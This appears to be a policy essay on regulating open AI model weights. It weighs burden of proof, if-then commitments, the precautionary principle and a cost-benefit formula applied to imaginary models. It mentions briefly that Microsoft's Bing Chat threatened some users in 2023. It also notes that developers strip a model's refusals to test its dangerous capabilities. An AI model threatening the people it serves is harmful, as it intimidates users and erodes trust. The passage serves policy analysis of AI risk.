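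Access would then depend on the result. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but would clearly help science, credentialed researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get access to the health data in UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. If no arrangement were safe, nobody outside the company would get the weights.

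There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, who chooses to create the risk and knows the model best, while the people who might die in an epidemic had no say. European pesticide law already requires a manufacturer to establish that its product does not harm human health before selling it. Özcan and colleagues also object that without a common standard, one company can publish what another would consider too dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, which did not measure the dangers that worried Anthropic.

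The position is older than that report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI, defended it in the consultation that preceded NTIA's 2024 report. In *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI said that existing models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and that opening them up further had advantages. But it wanted to set a precedent for later models, under which developers publish only if they can be confident that the release will not cause significant harm. It wrote that developers should not be allowed to "impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public". MIRI admitted that closing models would keep outside researchers from essential safety work, and suggested that the government pay for forms of limited access.

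But MIRI also said that nobody can yet rule out a dangerous capability, even in a finished model, because someone may later retrain the model or find a better way to prompt it. If that is right, no developer of a very capable model can meet MIRI's standard, and its burden of proof is in effect a ban on release. Özcan and colleagues ask for less than certainty but do not say how much risk may remain, so a developer could spend a year on tests without knowing whether the results would be good enough.

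### Test every capable model and limit the dangerous ones

As a compromise, a government could require testing based on a general forecast of risk alone, but would need a measured dangerous capability before imposing anything stricter. Amodei's proposal of July 2026 leans toward this approach.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want countries to agree not to release the weights of models that match expert virologists. They also want governments to test whether AI systems could help non-experts make biological weapons, or make the work much easier for experts. They argue that governments must be involved because much of what is known about such weapons is classified. The agreement would apply to a model even if no intelligence service knew of a terrorist group that wanted it.

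Many AI companies have voluntarily adopted if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time. Nobody can monitor how downloaded weights are used, so the developer of an open model may have to commit to not publishing it instead. Under Meta's framework, the company may release a model of moderate risk with suitable safeguards, does not release one of high risk, and stops developing one of critical risk.

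An if-then commitment fixes the consequence before anyone knows the result, so neither side can move the threshold afterwards. Its weak point is the condition, which is often vague. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks rarely state a risk threshold as a number, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply. The virologist threshold is also vague, because it could refer to a written test or to practical help for beginners in a laboratory. The best models may already have passed it if it refers to a written test, but the trial by Hong and colleagues leaves this uncertain if it refers to practical help.

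### When the evidence comes too late

AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so all three positions face Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Writing of the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced early results from a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note warning that policymakers will often have to weigh imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence.

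*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers work on some risks now and defer others until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved, since that evidence may show that the worry was unfounded. A regulator could do the same, by testing whether models can help with viruses this year while leaving a more remote danger to researchers.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding evidence can stop people from collecting it. If the only evidence that would justify a limit appears after the release, a government that requires that evidence before setting a limit has already decided to allow the release, even though the requirement looks neutral.

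Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. There is also no record of dangers that have never occurred before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence about AI, but it does not show that they are wrong, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they are a varied group.

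Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. For a process rule, they argue, the same lack of understanding is a reason to act sooner, because the rule produces the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they found that the United States had only one of the 15 in place, a government institute for AI.

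Critics might object that these duties are the first step towards heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A process rule can also turn into a substantive one, which is a harder problem. If Alder's developer must finish a year of tests before it publishes, the duty to test becomes a one-year ban. The argument for requiring tests on the basis of a forecast alone therefore holds only while the tests are fairly quick and cheap.

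### Precaution has victims too

Supporters of early limits often appeal to the precautionary approach. According to Janssen and van Asselt, it has no single accepted definition, but the best-known version is in the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment. Under that version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". It does not require them to stop everything that might be dangerous, or specify how much uncertainty is too much.

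The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a government that must avoid every serious possible harm cannot do anything, because restrictions create risks too. If officials keep a medicine off the market until they are sure it is safe, some patients may die waiting for it. People overlook these patients because they focus on the danger the rule is meant to prevent. Sunstein still favoured precautions against catastrophes, provided that officials also consider the harm and expense the precautions cause.

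A limit on open weights could have victims of this kind. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that taking virology out of a model might frustrate a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. They recommend relying more on adaptation, which means reducing the damage a given capability does once people have it. Society can make misuse harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the harm afterwards. They want adaptation in addition to limits on models, because they expect those limits to work less well as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

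A European court has had to decide how much evidence a precaution needs. The European Union withdrew permission to use a Pfizer antibiotic in animal feed, because resistance to it might pass from animals to people. Pfizer sued, claiming that the authorities had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the precautionary principle. On 11 September 2002, the Court of First Instance in Luxembourg upheld the ban (*Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, Times Higher Education, 2002). The judges rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

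*Precautionary Principle*, an analysis of the court's case law, quotes the standard the judges used in *Pfizer Animal Health*. The authorities could act without conclusive scientific evidence that the risk was real, but they could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody had verified scientifically. They first had to assess how likely and how serious the harm would be.

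The case was about a product, not a publication, so a court might demand more before it let a government withhold weights. The compromise still fits the order of steps the court wanted, with an assessment before a ban. Testing Alder is that kind of assessment, whereas banning it because coding models in general are getting better at hacking would come close to conjecture.

### How likely must the catastrophe be?

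A formula shows what such an assessment must establish. Let p be the probability that a release leads to a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, e the share of that risk the limit would prevent, and C the burden of the limit, including the loss of all the good the model would have done.

If the government does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it imposes the limit, the expected loss is p(1 − e)L, and society also pays C. The limit is worthwhile if

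pL > p(1 − e)L + C, which simplifies to p × e × L > C.

The probability therefore has to exceed C/(eL). Take Rowan, the imaginary model that helped beginners make a harmless virus. Suppose an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage and withholding Rowan would cost $2 billion. If no similar model is available, withholding it might remove 30 per cent of the risk, so e is 0.3. The threshold is then $2 billion divided by $300 billion, or 0.67 per cent. The government should withhold Rowan if it thinks the chance of such an epidemic is higher than that.

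Now suppose a foreign company is about to publish a model nearly as good, so that withholding Rowan prevents only 2 per cent of the risk. The threshold rises to $2 billion divided by $20 billion, or 10 per cent. Rowan is as dangerous as before, but the government needs a probability 15 times as high to justify the same limit. Judge Warren's comparison of errors in the hydrogen bomb case left out e, as if an injunction would remove the danger entirely.

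Cheaper measures also raise the threshold for p. If DNA companies screened their orders well enough to prevent a third of the catastrophes, the limit could help only with the other two thirds. With e at 0.3, p would then have to be above 1 per cent instead of 0.67 per cent. A government should therefore compare a limit with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing.

### What a test is worth

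The formula treats the decision as final, but only publishing the weights is irreversible. A government therefore has a reason to wait if it can learn something in the meantime.

Suppose nobody has tested Rowan yet. There is a one in ten chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would carry a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise releasing it carries no risk. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent, below the threshold of 0.67 per cent. Withholding Rowan would prevent an expected loss of $600 million at a cost of $2 billion, so publishing it immediately is better than banning it.

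Testing the model first may be better than either publishing or withholding it without a test. Suppose that for $100 million, including the cost of a short delay, testers could find out whether the model Rowan is dangerous. Nine times out of ten they would find it harmless, and the developer could publish it. If they found it dangerous, withholding it would prevent an expected loss of $6 billion at a cost of $2 billion, a gain of $4 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth $400 million, $300 million more than the test costs.

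The developer cannot recall Rowan's weights after releasing them, even if a later test goes badly, so test results are useful only if they come before release. A duty to test also achieves little if the developer releases the weights regardless of the results and nobody can stop it.

The test must also be reasonably accurate. If it caught only half of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged one harmless model in ten, its expected benefit would fall from $400 million to $20 million, less than its cost. We learn nothing by waiting without a test, although postponing the danger and allowing time for repairs has some value. A delay is never fully reversible, because a small company may run out of money or a patient may die before the model becomes available.

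### Where the formula fails

Often nobody knows p. If one expert says 0.01 per cent and another says 5 per cent, and the threshold for Rowan lies between them, the formula can't be used to tell which expert is right. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who think it is meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, since there are no past data to check the estimates against. Their objection applies less to Rowan, because the trial with beginners gives information about one step towards a catastrophe. The rest, such as how many people would want to make a deadly virus, is still guesswork.

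Like Judge Warren's comparison, the formula also favours whoever describes the worst disaster. If the loss is human extinction and L includes everyone who might have lived later, any possible scenario, however unlikely, can justify a ban. But somebody else can describe an equally speculative scenario in which the withheld model would have stopped a plague, and the formula gives no way to choose between them. The court's refusal in *Pfizer* to act on conjecture sensibly guards against this. But it could also exclude a real danger that nobody has studied, which is another reason to let a forecast trigger research or a test.

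Finally, some rights cannot be overridden merely because doing so would bring a net benefit. A government may not ban a truthful newspaper article just because the ban would save more money than it costs. If weights are speech, a court will require more than a favourable calculation to uphold a limit on releasing them. The people at risk may also object to this weighing, because they did not agree to be exposed to an epidemic so that others could have cheaper software. A government should therefore use the formula to find out which facts matter and how strong the case for a limit is, but a favourable result does not settle whether the limit is permissible.

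### Splitting the burden

In law, the burden of proof has two parts. The side with the burden of production has to present evidence. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if that evidence leaves the judge undecided. The same side often has both burdens, but a rule on open weights could assign each to a different side.

The developer can usually produce evidence about a model more cheaply than anyone else, because it already has the weights, the hardware to run them and engineers who can remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing it. If the government had to produce this evidence, the developer would be safest finding out as little as possible. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents in court. Requiring developers to run the tests before they can publish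 removes this reason to avoid learning about the dangers.

A developer has a reason to choose easy tests, so outsiders must be able to check them. MIRI's submission contains three good questions for doing so. Did the testers bring out everything the model can do? Do the practice tasks measure the dangerous ability? Do they cover all the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm? No developer can answer the last question completely, so a regulator would have to publish a list of dangers in advance and accept that the list may be incomplete.

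Other evidence is easier for the government to get than for a developer. Its intelligence services may know who wants to make a weapon, its scientists know which steps are hardest, and it can more easily find out whether DNA companies are screening their orders. A developer can't show that no terrorist will download its model, and should not have to.

The burden of persuasion is a different matter. Once the developer has run the required tests, the government should have to persuade an independent decision-maker that a serious limit is justified. Otherwise officials could always ask for one more test. How much they have to show should depend on how severe the limit is and how long it lasts. One reasonable division is this:

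| Limit | Evidence the government needs | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and report | A well-supported forecast about models of this kind | The developer must still test |
| Delay of up to three months | Early test results that suggest a serious danger | The developer may publish when the period ends |
| Staged access for up to a year | Measured capability and marginal risk | The developer may publish |
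| Refusal of a licence, with regular review | The same, plus strong evidence that refusal would prevent much of the harm and that milder measures would not | The developer may publish |
| Permanent ban on a class of models | Strong evidence that the danger will last and that the ban will keep working | The government may not impose the ban |

The table does not include an identified attacker, because the government can justify each of these limits without one. News of a real plot would still raise p, perhaps enough to support an urgent order before the tests are finished, although an arrest might do more good.

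The first row needs a way to decide who has to test. Legislators generally go by the computing power used in training. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, since a mistake only causes some unnecessary paperwork. But MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to match a given model halves about every eight months, so a threshold that is right today would have to fall to an eighth of its level within two years. A small developer also can't afford a laboratory trial with 153 people. It could start with a cheap standard test, and the government could pay for the expensive one if the first result was worrying.

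A short limit can be harder to justify than a long one. Suppose delaying Rowan by six months costs $200 million, a tenth as much as withholding it, but prevents only 2 per cent of the risk. The threshold is then 1 per cent, higher than the 0.67 per cent for withholding it. If health authorities and DNA companies use the six months well, the delay might prevent 5 per cent of the risk, which would lower the threshold to 0.4 per cent. A government that asks for a delay should therefore have to say who will do what with the time.

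Long limits have a different weakness. The facts that justified them can change. The government may be right to withhold Rowan in March, when no other model comes close. If a foreign company publishes a model equal to it in September, withholding Rowan may prevent only 2 per cent of the risk, which would put the threshold back at 10 per cent. The government should then have to make its case again or let the order lapse, even though Rowan is as dangerous as it was in March.
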